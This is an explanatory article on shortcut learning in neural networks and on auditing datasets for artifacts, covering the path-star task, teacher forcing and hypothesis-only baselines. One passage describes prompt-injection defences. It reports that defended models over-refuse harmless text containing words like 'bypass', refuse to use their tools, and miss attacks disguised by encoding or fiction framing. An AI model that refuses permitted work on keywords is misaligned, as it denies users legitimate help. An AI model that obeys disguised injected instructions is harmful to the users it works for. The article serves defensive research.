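# Training-Data Artifacts That Let Models Bypass the Intended Computation, and How to Detect Them

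## What a training-data artifact is and why models rely on it

A training-data artifact is a regularity in a model's training examples that predicts the right answer but is not part of the task. Training adjusts the model's weights, a large set of internal numbers, until its outputs match the answers in those examples. It measures only whether the outputs match, not how the model produced them. So if the correct option in a multiple-choice set is usually in the same position, or if good responses usually share a format, the model can learn to rely on that position or format. It then appears competent until someone tests it on data without the pattern.

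Suppose a model receives two numbers and must name the larger. Its designers wrote 1,000 training items, and by accident the larger number comes second in 900 of them. A model that always names the second number would score 90% on the training data without comparing the numbers, and about 90% on any test set the designers write in the same way. It would score 0% on items where the larger number comes first.

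The artifact here is the tendency of the larger number to come second. The *intended computation* is the procedure the designers want the model to carry out, which here is comparing the two numbers. "Say the second number" is a *shortcut*, a rule learned from an artifact that gives right answers on the training data without the intended computation. Test items are *in-distribution* if they come from the same process as the training items and *out-of-distribution* otherwise. A test set in which the larger number comes first half the time is out-of-distribution. The shortcut would score 50% on it, which looks like guessing. A set in which the larger number always comes first is more informative, because the shortcut scores 0% on it while guessing still scores about 50%. A *conflict set* is a test set like this one, on which the shortcut and the intended computation always give different answers.

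The smallest useful test is a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ only in one chosen feature. Given "17, 42" and then "42, 17", a model that compares the numbers answers 42 both times, while a model that always picks the second number answers 42 and then 17. Both models answer correctly whenever the larger number comes second, so no quantity of such items could distinguish them.

A dataset can contain an artifact that a model does not use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation as a property of the data, which becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. The survey also sorts spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds really do appear on water more often than landbirds, and more careful data collection would not change that. Others come from the way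 people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The lopsided order of the two numbers is of this second kind, and the designers could remove it by writing better items.

### Clever Hans and the 2020 definition

Psychologists encountered this problem before neural networks existed. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped out answers to arithmetic and calendar questions with a hoof. A commission of 13 people looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the person and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst concluded that people tensed as the taps approached the right number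 and relaxed when the horse reached it, and that Hans stopped at the change. Von Osten was honest, and the commission was right that nobody was cheating, but its search for tricks had missed these unintentional cues.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the main source of the modern vocabulary. It collects failures from vision, language and game-playing, argues that they have one cause, and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In one case, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had made the scan, for instance from a metal token in the image, and combining that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The classifier did badly on scans from new hospitals.

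In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve such a dataset: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned location, and did no better than random guessing once location stopped predicting shape. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. The data alone therefore cannot explain which rule a model learns.

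### Why training settles on a shortcut

Models rely on artifacts partly because doing so can greatly reduce the training loss. Suppose the two-number model ignores the numbers and assigns probability p to "second" on every item. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so the average loss is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5, which is pure guessing, the loss is 0.693. At p = 0.9 it is 0.325, so learning a single constant removes more than half the loss.

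Each training item pushes on the model's preference for "second" in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. When the model gives "second" a probability of 0.9, the 900 items with the larger number second each push with 0.1, and the 100 exceptions each push the other way with 0.9. Both totals are 90, so the preference stops growing. To reduce the loss further, the model has to tell the exceptions apart from the rest, either by comparing the numbers or by memorising 100 items. If all 1,000 items had the larger number second, the loss could fall almost to zero on the shortcut alone, leaving almost nothing to push the model towards comparison.

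That shows why a shortcut can be good enough, but not why a model would learn it first when a better feature is present, since comparison, unlike position, is always right. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work had not distinguished. *Predictivity* is how often the feature alone gives the right label. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

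Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability independently by generating datasets with two features. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut feature had a predictivity of 0.9 or less. Each feature was a number drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depended on the class. To make the input, they multiplied each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, scaled the two resulting vectors, and added them. The scale sets a feature's availability. Scaling the shortcut feature up 64 times makes it a much larger part of the input but adds no information about the label. After training each network on 3,200 items, the researchers tested it at 900 combinations of the two features and measured how far its decisions followed the shortcut feature instead of the core one. They subtracted the same measure for the statistically optimal classifier,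 because the features were correlated and some use of the weaker one was correct.

Networks relied on the more available feature even when it predicted the label less well (for example, 0.85 against 0.9, with the 64-fold scaling), and deeper networks relied on it more. Linear models showed almost no such bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units (ReLU or Tanh) was enough to create one. Hermann and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, feature scale does not bias a linear network, while a ReLU network always relies more on the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof approximates the ReLU network's behaviour with a polynomial and assumes nearly noiseless data, so the experiments are probably the better guide to real networks. The bias also appeared in photographs of birds. Although the bird predicted the label 99% of the time,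 a standard vision network still depended on the background far more than an optimal classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour weakened this dependence.

### Position as an easy feature

For text, position seems to be about as available as a feature gets. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, studied extractive question answering, where a model must mark the words in a passage that answer a question. They compared three shortcuts:

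- look for the answer in the first sentence;
- look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question;
- pick the only name or date of the type that the question asks for.

They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, two widely used language models of the time, on items where all three rules worked, then tested them on items where only one did. On both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, both models scored highest where only the position rule worked, and most of that gain came within the first several hundred training steps. The models also learned the other two rules to some extent, since they did better when either one worked than when none did.

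Shinoda and colleagues then measured how easy each shortcut is to learn. They trained a model on growing portions of a dataset and counted the bits needed to correct its predictions on each new portion. Datasets that are easier to learn require fewer bits. With BERT on NaturalQuestions, items that followed only the position rule required 6.28 kilobits, compared with 12.24 for word matching and 11.76 for type matching. The one exception was RoBERTa on SQuAD, where word matching required fewer bits than position (3.73 against 4.22). They tested other shortcuts on multiple-choice questions. Early in training, the models relied more on overlap between the option and the passage, but they ended up relying more on single words that correlate with the correct option.

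They also tested how many counterexamples it takes to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. When BERT was trained on 5,000 SQuAD items, 70% of them had to break the position rule before it did equally well on items that followed the rule and items that broke it. By that standard, the 100 exceptions in the two-number data are far too few. The less learnable shortcuts were harder to counteract, and for word matching and type matching the performance gap persisted at almost every proportion of counterexamples.

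Models' reliance on position may come partly from their architecture. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, show mathematically that the design behind most language models favours some positions over others, often the beginning and end of the input. But training data appear able to override this tendency. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) examines models that rank documents by their similarity to a query. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis with experimental support, that these models learn a position bias when the location of the evidence correlates with relevance in training. Under this hypothesis, reversing the correlation reverses the bias, spreading the evidence evenly flattens it, and the data override a model's existing tendency when the two conflict.

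### A proof for one case, and its limits

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that ordinary training can make a network depend completely on a shortcut. In their setting, an input is a list of d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match, and neither coordinate alone helps predict it. The third coordinate is the shortcut, and it equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases. The remaining coordinates are noise. The network has two layers with ReLU units and is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of making small corrections after each batch of examples.

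Without the third coordinate, a network of this kind learns XOR from roughly d examples, times some power of log d. The theorem covers the case where the third coordinate is present and λ shrinks faster than 1/log d. At the same stage of training, the network is then right on at least a 1 − d^(−C) fraction of the inputs where the third coordinate agrees with the label, and on at most a d^(−C) fraction of those where it disagrees, for some large constant C. As d grows, these accuracies tend to 100% and 0%, which are the accuracies of the rule "say the second number".

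In the proof, each unit's weight on the third coordinate very early takes the sign that makes it useful, then grows geometrically. The weights for XOR also grow geometrically, but their increase per step is smaller by a factor of about √d, so the shortcut becomes large long before they do. The network then classifies the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label correctly and with high confidence. Their loss nearly vanishes, and the gradient that would have trained XOR shrinks exponentially.

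The requirement on λ is a serious restriction because it makes the exceptions a vanishing share of the data, so the theorem doesn't cover a steady 10%. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the argument fails there because the shortcut weight grows only until the network's confidence in the shortcut reaches 1 − λ, the same balance point as the 0.9 in the two-number calculation. The weight can then overshoot and shrink, which allows XOR to grow. In their simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others carried the shortcut, which never disappeared. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported the same division in experiments, with spurious features persisting after the network had fully learned the core ones.

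In a calculation for a single idealised unit, XOR, the intended feature, grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of examples that are exceptions. The rate is about 0.40 when a tenth of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when a hundredth are, so XOR needs more than four times as long to catch up in the second case. The safest reading is that models learn shortcuts early and sometimes learn the intended computation later, at a speed that depends heavily on the exceptions.

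### How far more data helps

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of the data, counting the bits that state the rule and the bits that correct its mistakes. With one exception in ten, correcting "say the second number" takes about 0.47 bits per item, or 469 bits for 1,000 items and 47 bits for 100. Comparison needs no corrections but takes longer to state. If stating it takes 300 more bits, comparison gives the shorter total description for 1,000 items but the longer one for 100.

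On this account, more data moves a learner from the shortcut to the intended rule once the corrections this saves outweigh the added complexity. Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features along the predicted path. But if every item fits the artifact, the shortcut needs no corrections at any dataset size, so adding similar data will not help. Geirhos and colleagues likewise observed that scale had not removed the systematic biases in large image collections.

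### The parts of a transformer

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or digits, and each token has a *position* in the sequence. At every position the model keeps a list of numbers, which it revises in a series of *layers*. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from some positions to others, and a small network then processes each position on its own. In models that generate text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can combine information from the whole input, and the model produces its answer there. The numbers computed along the way are called *activations*, and they change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training.

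One attention head that copies whatever is in the second position would be enough to "say the second number". To compare the numbers, a model has to bring both to one place and then perform a computation on them. A model can also rely on simple copying during *teacher forcing*, where training supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer. Researchers call one result of this the "Clever Hans cheat".

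Transformers may be especially prone to ignoring complicated features. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared them with plain multilayer networks on parity problems, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer bit strings make the feature less available, and random label flips make it less predictive. Transformers were less affected by the flips than the plain networks were, but more affected by the length. The comparison is loose because the networks differed in size by a factor of about 35, and in their training settings. In one test, Paren combined a perfectly predictive feature with five short ones that were right only 60% of the time. Trained on 8,000 items, both architectures fitted the data almost perfectly but mostly failed to use the perfectly predictive feature once it was ten bits long.

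*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) uses a task similar to the two-number example. Small transformers read five integers and had to say whether the sum was odd or even. In 90% of the training items, the first integer alone (or, in another version, the largest) gave the same answer as the sum. At most 2 of 30 training runs with one-layer models reached full accuracy on the conflict set, and in the largest-integer version accuracy on that set stayed near zero. With two layers and two heads, 23 of 30 runs reached full accuracy in each version. Chou and Hoang think the larger models learn to use the sum because the exceptions, the training items where the shortcut fails, keep producing a strong training signal after the ordinary items have stopped. In the one-head models that kept relying on the shortcut, the signal from the exceptions was 8.8 times as strong as the signal from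 ordinary items, close to the nine-to-one ratio calculated earlier.

Surprisingly, none of those two-layer models learned the sum when the artifact was removed entirely. This result alone is not enough reason to keep artifacts in training data. A run counted as a success if it reached full accuracy at any checkpoint, and some runs later lost accuracy. In another task from the same paper, one-layer models did better than two-layer ones.

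Attention patterns gave partial evidence of what the models were doing. When the shortcut was the largest integer, trapped one-layer models put 99% of their attention on it. When the shortcut was the first integer, one-layer, one-head models followed it but never put more than 10% of their attention on the first position, so someone who looked only at attention would have missed the shortcut. Chou and Hoang suspect that it relied on how the model encodes tokens.

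A stronger method is to intervene on the model's components. *Ablation* switches a component off. When Chou and Hoang zeroed the attention in a trapped one-layer model, accuracy on the conflict set rose by 42 percentage points. *Activation patching* replaces an activation instead of deleting it. For example, we can run the two-number model on "17, 42", save the output of one head, and substitute it for that head's output when the model runs on "42, 17". If this changes the model's answer from 17 to 42, the answer depends on that head's output.

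## Listing the shortcuts that the data allows

Before testing a model for shortcuts, an auditor needs to know which shortcuts are possible. To find them, the auditor writes down the intended computation step by step, notes which parts of the input each step needs, and then searches for simpler rules that give the same answers on the training items. Rules that give the same answer on every item are the most serious, but a rule that does so on 90% of them, like "say the second number", also belongs on the list.

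The path-star task, from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), is good practice for listing shortcuts because its intended computation is short enough to write out in full. The task uses a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, in which several arms of equal length run outwards from a central start node. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then gives the start and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model must write the path from the start to the goal.

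Suppose that there are two arms, 5 → 12 → 3 → 8 and 5 → 7 → 20 → 14. The prompt might list the edges as 3–8, 5–7, 20–14, 12–3, 7–20, 5–12, always with the node nearer the start first, and then give 5 as the start and 8 as the goal. The easiest method works backwards:

1. Find the edge that ends at 8. It begins at 3.
2. Find the edge that ends at 3. It begins at 12.
3. Find the edge that ends at 12. It begins at 5, which is the start.
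4. Write these nodes in reverse order: 5, 12, 3, 8.

The only real decision is whether the first node after the start is 12 or 7, and the model has to make it before writing the rest of the path.

Writing out the steps exposes one shortcut. If each arm had only two nodes beyond the start, the correct first node would be the goal's neighbour, and the model could find it with a single lookup. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) excluded such graphs from their experiments in *The Depth Ceiling* for this reason.

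### Order and position

The order in which an item presents its parts can encode the answer. For example, arithmetic problems may list their premises in the order the solution uses them. In the path-star task, shuffling the edges prevents this. If whole arms were shuffled instead, the prompt would still contain the run "5–12, 12–3, 3–8". The correct first node would then always appear the same number of tokens before the goal, so a model could find it by counting back from the goal, without following any edges.

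Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained small decoder-only transformers (which read and write from left to right) on both versions, with the start and goal placed before the edges. All 11 training runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five when the arms stayed in order, but none succeeded when the edges were in random order. The successful models may have counted back, so their success is not evidence of graph search unless that shortcut is ruled out.

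The position of the answer can be an artifact too, as with the question-answering models that learned to look in the first sentence. In path-star data where every graph has the same size, the start is always the first token of the answer and the goal is always the last. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, points out that a model can fill both places by copying from the prompt. Because the copied tokens are correct, training does not push the model to learn the last step of the backward search, which is to check that the node it has reached is next to the start. Training on arms of different lengths removes this shortcut.

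### Formatting and telltale words

Formatting becomes an artifact when items with different answers come from different writers, programs or templates. In preference data, for example, the better response may tend to be longer or contain more markup. Single words can reveal the answer in the same way, and both problems can arise in training meant to make AI agents safer.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email or web page. Developers defend against it by training the model on pairs of harmless and attacking inputs. One such defence, StruQ, uses XML tags to separate instructions from the text the agent retrieves. Another, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer safe responses. The intended computation is to work out whether the text would make the agent do something its user did not ask for. A simpler rule is to refuse any text containing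 words that are common in attacks, such as "bypass" or "override".

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave defended and undefended models 61 harmless technical passages that used such words, for instance about bypassing certificate validation in a development environment. The undefended versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B refused none of them, while the versions trained with StruQ or SecAlign refused between 25% and 71%. Li and Zhao also wrote 289 attacks that avoided obvious keywords, by encoding the text or presenting the request as fiction. Llama-3-8B refused 83% of these without a defence, 37% after StruQ and 27% after SecAlign. A keyword rule would produce both results, since it refuses harmless text that has the keywords and misses attacks that lack them. (Mistral-7B refused only 13% of the attacks to begin with, so its figures reveal less.)

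The defended models also lost basic competence. Li and Zhao set them 97 ordinary tasks, such as finding a report in a folder. On the first step, before the agent had read any outside text, the undefended models failed to produce a valid action 2–3% of the time, compared with 46–77% for models with StruQ or SecAlign. The SecAlign models refused to use their tools, and the StruQ models mostly produced malformed commands. Their task completion rate fell by 6 to 50 percentage points. This damage is avoidable, since Meta's own version of SecAlign, on Llama-3.1-8B, failed on only 5% of first steps and its completion rate fell by only one percentage point.

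Li and Zhao attribute all of this to shortcut learning. They also cite an earlier study of single-turn defences, *Defenses against prompt attacks learn surface heuristics* (Li and colleagues, 2026), as finding that defended models rely on the position of text as well as on trigger words. The evidence for a keyword rule is fairly good, although it comes from patterns of errors and not from the training data. The first-step failures are harder to explain this way, because they happen before any suspicious text arrives. Perhaps training on single-turn examples made the models worse at writing valid tool commands. The malformed commands after StruQ might reflect reliance on its tags, but the experiments don't distinguish that from ordinary forgetting.

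### Traces left by a data generator

When a program writes the training data, anything it holds constant can become a shortcut. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a path-finding generator that takes several precautions against this. It adds two decoys of the same length as the two correct routes, so length does not identify a correct route. It also adds random side branches, which make a node's immediate surroundings less revealing, and shuffles the edges. But the start is always node 1, the goal is always node 2, and every correct answer has the form 1, a, b, 2. A model that learned only to start with 1 and end with 2 would get half the tokens right.

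Other traces are algebraic and much harder to notice. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) trained two-layer transformers to find out how much longer a model takes to learn a computation with more parts. The training data were sequences of numbers from 0 to 63, and at some positions the next number was the sum of the previous K numbers modulo 64. Dong treated K as the number of parts.

When two neighbouring positions both follow the rule, their sums overlap. Writing s_t for the number at position t:

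s_t = s_(t−1) + s_(t−2) + … + s_(t−K)

s_(t−1) = s_(t−2) + s_(t−3) + … + s_(t−K−1)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the shared terms and leaves s_t = 2s_(t−1) − s_(t−K−1). With K = 3, for example, the numbers 5, 9, 2 are followed by 16. The next number is 27, whether computed as the full sum, 9 + 2 + 16, or with the shortcut, 2 × 16 − 5. The shortcut needs only two earlier numbers, however large K is.

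Models took 300 steps to learn at K = 2 and 1,738 at K = 3, but only 1,175, 938 and 962 at K = 4, 5 and 6, although a longer sum should not be easier to learn. Dong first suspected that the models were learning partial sums, but found no sign of this in eight runs. The explanation came from a conflict set of positions where the sum rule applied but the previous position had not followed it, so the shortcut gave the wrong number. Accuracy on these positions was 94% of the accuracy elsewhere at K = 2, where the shortcut is no simpler than the sum, but only 11% of it at K = 3. At K = 4 the models got 1.5% of the conflict set right, about the same as guessing. Dong withdrew the results for K = 3 and above as measurements of learning a K-part sum.

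Dong had met the problem twice before, in a task that collapsed into copying a single token and in a lookup task that models solved by exploiting repeating cycles. Three design rules for synthetic tasks came out of this:

- Search for algebraic identities that link the target at one position to the targets nearby, since these produce simpler solutions.
- Build a conflict set, and report accuracy on it separately instead of giving one overall figure.
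- Prefer designs that provably contain no such shortcut.

Dong's replacement task follows the third rule. The model answers parity questions like Paren's, each about K particular bits in a random sequence. The questions are far enough apart that no earlier answer falls among the bits a question depends on. Knowing only K − 1 of those bits gives a 50% chance of being right. Proofs like this are seldom possible for collected data, but the second rule applies there unchanged.

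### Correct tokens revealed during training

A shortcut can also come from the training procedure. Most language models learn by teacher forcing, which *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes as the implicit standard for transformers. During training, the model predicts each token of an answer from the correct earlier tokens, but when it generates an answer for a user, it has only the earlier tokens it produced itself.

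For the answer 5, 12, 3, 8, teacher forcing makes each token a separate prediction problem. To predict 3, the model is given the prompt followed by 5, 12, so it can find the edge in the prompt that begins with 12 and copy the other end. The same lookup gives 8 once the model is given 3. It fails only for 12, because two edges begin at 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat. The lookup doesn't use the goal, and transformers learn it easily. It resembles an *induction head*, a common type of attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next.

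Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs, labelling the nodes with numbers drawn from 100 possibilities, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The models reached 100% accuracy on the training graphs. On the test graphs they got about 1/d of the paths right, where d is the number of arms, so about 50% with two arms and 20% with five. A model would get the same score if it chose an arm at random and then followed it correctly. Training for up to 500 passes through the data did not help the models that took less compute to train.

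Two further measurements support this reading. When the researchers gave the models a random neighbour of the start as if it were the correct first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult. Accuracy on the first node alone was about 1/d.

Averaging accuracy over tokens would hide the failure. On a graph with five arms and a path of five tokens, a model given the correct earlier tokens, as in training, would get the first node right 20% of the time and the other four tokens right every time, for an average of 84%. It would get only 20% of paths right when generating them by itself.

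A model that picks among five arms at random has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, on every first node, so it could still lower its loss considerably by learning to predict that node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it fails to learn this because a partly correct search for the node does not reduce the loss. They picture training as a search through chains of simple operations, such as "find this node in the list and output the token k places before it". With ten candidate operations and a path that takes four steps to trace back, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible chains. One wrong step leads to an arbitrary node, so a chain with three correct steps predicts the first node no better than a chain with none. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first node alone grows exponentially with the number of steps. In practice, the models reduced the remaining loss by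 memorising the training graphs.

The later nodes could have provided that missing training signal. The node just before the goal is one backward lookup away, the node before that is two away, and so on, so the model could have learned the backward lookups one step at a time. Once the model predicts all of those nodes by forward lookup, they no longer train it to look backward.

To test this, Bachmann and Nagarajan blocked the lookup by replacing the revealed answer tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. In most cases, the models then could not fit the training data. But with some of the easier graphs, they also solved the task on new graphs, including predicting the first node. In the case where accuracy was tracked for each token, it rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, as expected from the account. The researchers also kept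 teacher forcing but had models predict the path in reverse, from goal to start. Every step is then a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task.

### How much of the failure is due to the lookup

Frydenlund (2024) showed that removing the lookup is not enough for models to learn the task. Frydenlund trained models to output only the first node, which leaves no later tokens to look up, and all 11 runs failed for every number of arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the same experiment in the final version of their paper. The failure is consistent with their claim that the lookup uses up the training signal from the later nodes, because training on the first node alone also removes that signal. But it means that the task is hard for a reason other than the shortcut.

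Frydenlund found two contributing causes, the first of which is overfitting. With two arms, nine nodes and 100 possible labels, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ possible items, so a training set will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals. Without such pairs, a model can memorise accidental links between nodes and answers, and little in the data shows that the answer depends on the goal token. The second cause is that a decoder-only model can pass information only forwards through the prompt, so it needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first. Frydenlund added repeated graphs with different goals and switched to a larger encoder-only transformer, in which every position can use information from every other. That model solved the task in at least 91% of runs for two to five arms. Decoder-only models still failed whenever the edges were shuffled,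 although Frydenlund proved that such a model can represent a solution.

In the 2025 paper, Frydenlund got decoder-only models to learn the task with teacher forcing. The baseline still failed, even with freshly generated graphs throughout training and as few as nine nodes. Several separate changes each made small graphs learnable:

- hiding or corrupting some of the earlier answer tokens during training;
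- letting the goal in the prompt be any node on the arm, not only the last;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs.

Changing the goal or the arm lengths leaves the lookup fully available, so blocking it is not necessary. Frydenlund argues that each change creates easier versions of the same search. A goal two nodes from the start needs only a short trace, which the model can learn first and then extend. In a footnote, Frydenlund calls shortcuts "probably the symptom, not the illness". This view is closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's than the dispute suggests, since both blame the lack of credit for partial progress. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected similar failures in richer tasks, such as writing a story whose opening depends on a later backstory, but did not test this. Frydenlund thinks the failure is fragile and unlikely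 to be as strong elsewhere. However, none of the 2025 methods scaled to larger graphs, and in the original setup the any-node goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy at every data size tested, while training the model to predict the next two tokens at once reached 100% with 500,000 examples. On a binary tree, where every node on the path branches and the lookup no longer works, next-token training improved with more data. Predicting several tokens was still better in most settings, so removing the lookup explains only part of its benefit. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), however, models that predicted four tokens ahead failed on graphs with five arms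 of length five, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them.

Models that do not have to write from left to right also do well. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that models that fill in masked tokens reach near-perfect accuracy with five arms, compared with about 20% for the left-to-right baseline. *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Insertion Language Models* (2026) reports almost perfect accuracy for models that can insert tokens anywhere in the sequence.

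Xu and colleagues found a depth limit rather than complete failure. They asked for only the first node, trained each model on a single arm length, and counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to search back through arms with three nodes beyond the start, but not four. This is consistent with Frydenlund's failed baselines, whose smallest graphs had four. Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning turned off. Models trained on five-step graphs could handle up to eight steps at test time, yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search first, 20 training updates were enough for them to handle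 20 steps.

The path-star task was built to defeat next-token training, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls it a minimal adversarial example. It therefore can't show how common such failures are in ordinary text. It does show that an auditor has to check what information the model can use to predict each token, and that removing a shortcut is not enough by itself to make the intended computation learnable.

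### Questions to put to any dataset

- Which parts of the input does each step of the intended computation need, and how well could a rule do that ignored one of them?
- Do the parts of an item come in the order in which the solution uses them?
- Does the answer, or the passage that contains it, tend to be in the same place?
- Do items with different answers differ in length, markup, vocabulary or source?
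- If a program generated the data, what did it hold constant, and does any equation link one target to its neighbours?
- Which correct tokens can the model see while it predicts each part of the answer, and which parts could it then get by copying or a single lookup?
- Once a model has learned the shortcut, which items or tokens still favour the intended computation, and do any of them reward a partly correct version of it?
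- Which items would form a conflict set for each shortcut, and does the test set contain any?

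## Checking the dataset before training

After listing possible shortcuts, an auditor can use simple counts and a few small throwaway models to find out which ones the data reward, before anyone trains the main model.

### Partial-input baselines

A *partial-input baseline* is a model that receives too little of the input to do the task as intended. If it scores well anyway, something in the part it received predicts the answer. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps:

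1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items.
4. Test it on the reduced test items.

The third step is easy to skip. Testing a model on reduced items when it was trained on whole ones measures how it handles broken input, not what the remaining part predicts.

The founding result comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. For SNLI, a large NLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018) trained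 a classifier on only the hypotheses, using fastText, a simple method based on single words and word pairs. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied successor. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34–35%.

The workers' habits explain much of this. To contradict a caption, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". SNLI's instructions had probably primed them to do this, since the worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Length was also a clue to the label, since about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

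Other NLI datasets have the same weakness. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Replacing crowd workers with language models does not help much, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on data that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's data also did better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' outputs contain similar artifacts.

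### What score to expect without an artifact

A partial-input score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same input would score on clean data. Uniform guessing, the usual reference, is often the wrong one. In the two-number data, a baseline that receives no input can score 90% by learning that "second" is the more common answer. It makes sense to compute the score from always giving the most common answer, overall and for each type of question, before training anything.

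The remaining input may also carry legitimate information about the answer. Suppose the task is to say which of two numbers is larger, and the designers draw both evenly from 1 to 100 and put the larger one first half the time. A model that receives only the first number can still score about 75% by answering "second" when that number is low and "first" when it is high. Only a score well above 75% would point to an artifact.

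Small test sets make baseline scores noisy. On 200 four-option questions, guessing scores 25% on average with a standard error of about 3 points, so a baseline score of 30% is not convincing evidence of an artifact.

How well a shortcut scores also depends on the scoring rule. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Aegis, a benchmark that asks which agents in a group conversation made mistakes. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on micro-F1, which gives partial credit, nearly matching GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly right answers, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

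Many datasets have no separate training split. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, handle this with cross-validation. They divide the test set into five parts, fine-tune a text-only model on four, score it on the fifth, and rotate until every item has a score from a model that never trained on it. They then subtract the same model's score before fine-tuning, to separate what the model already knew from what it learned from patterns in this dataset.

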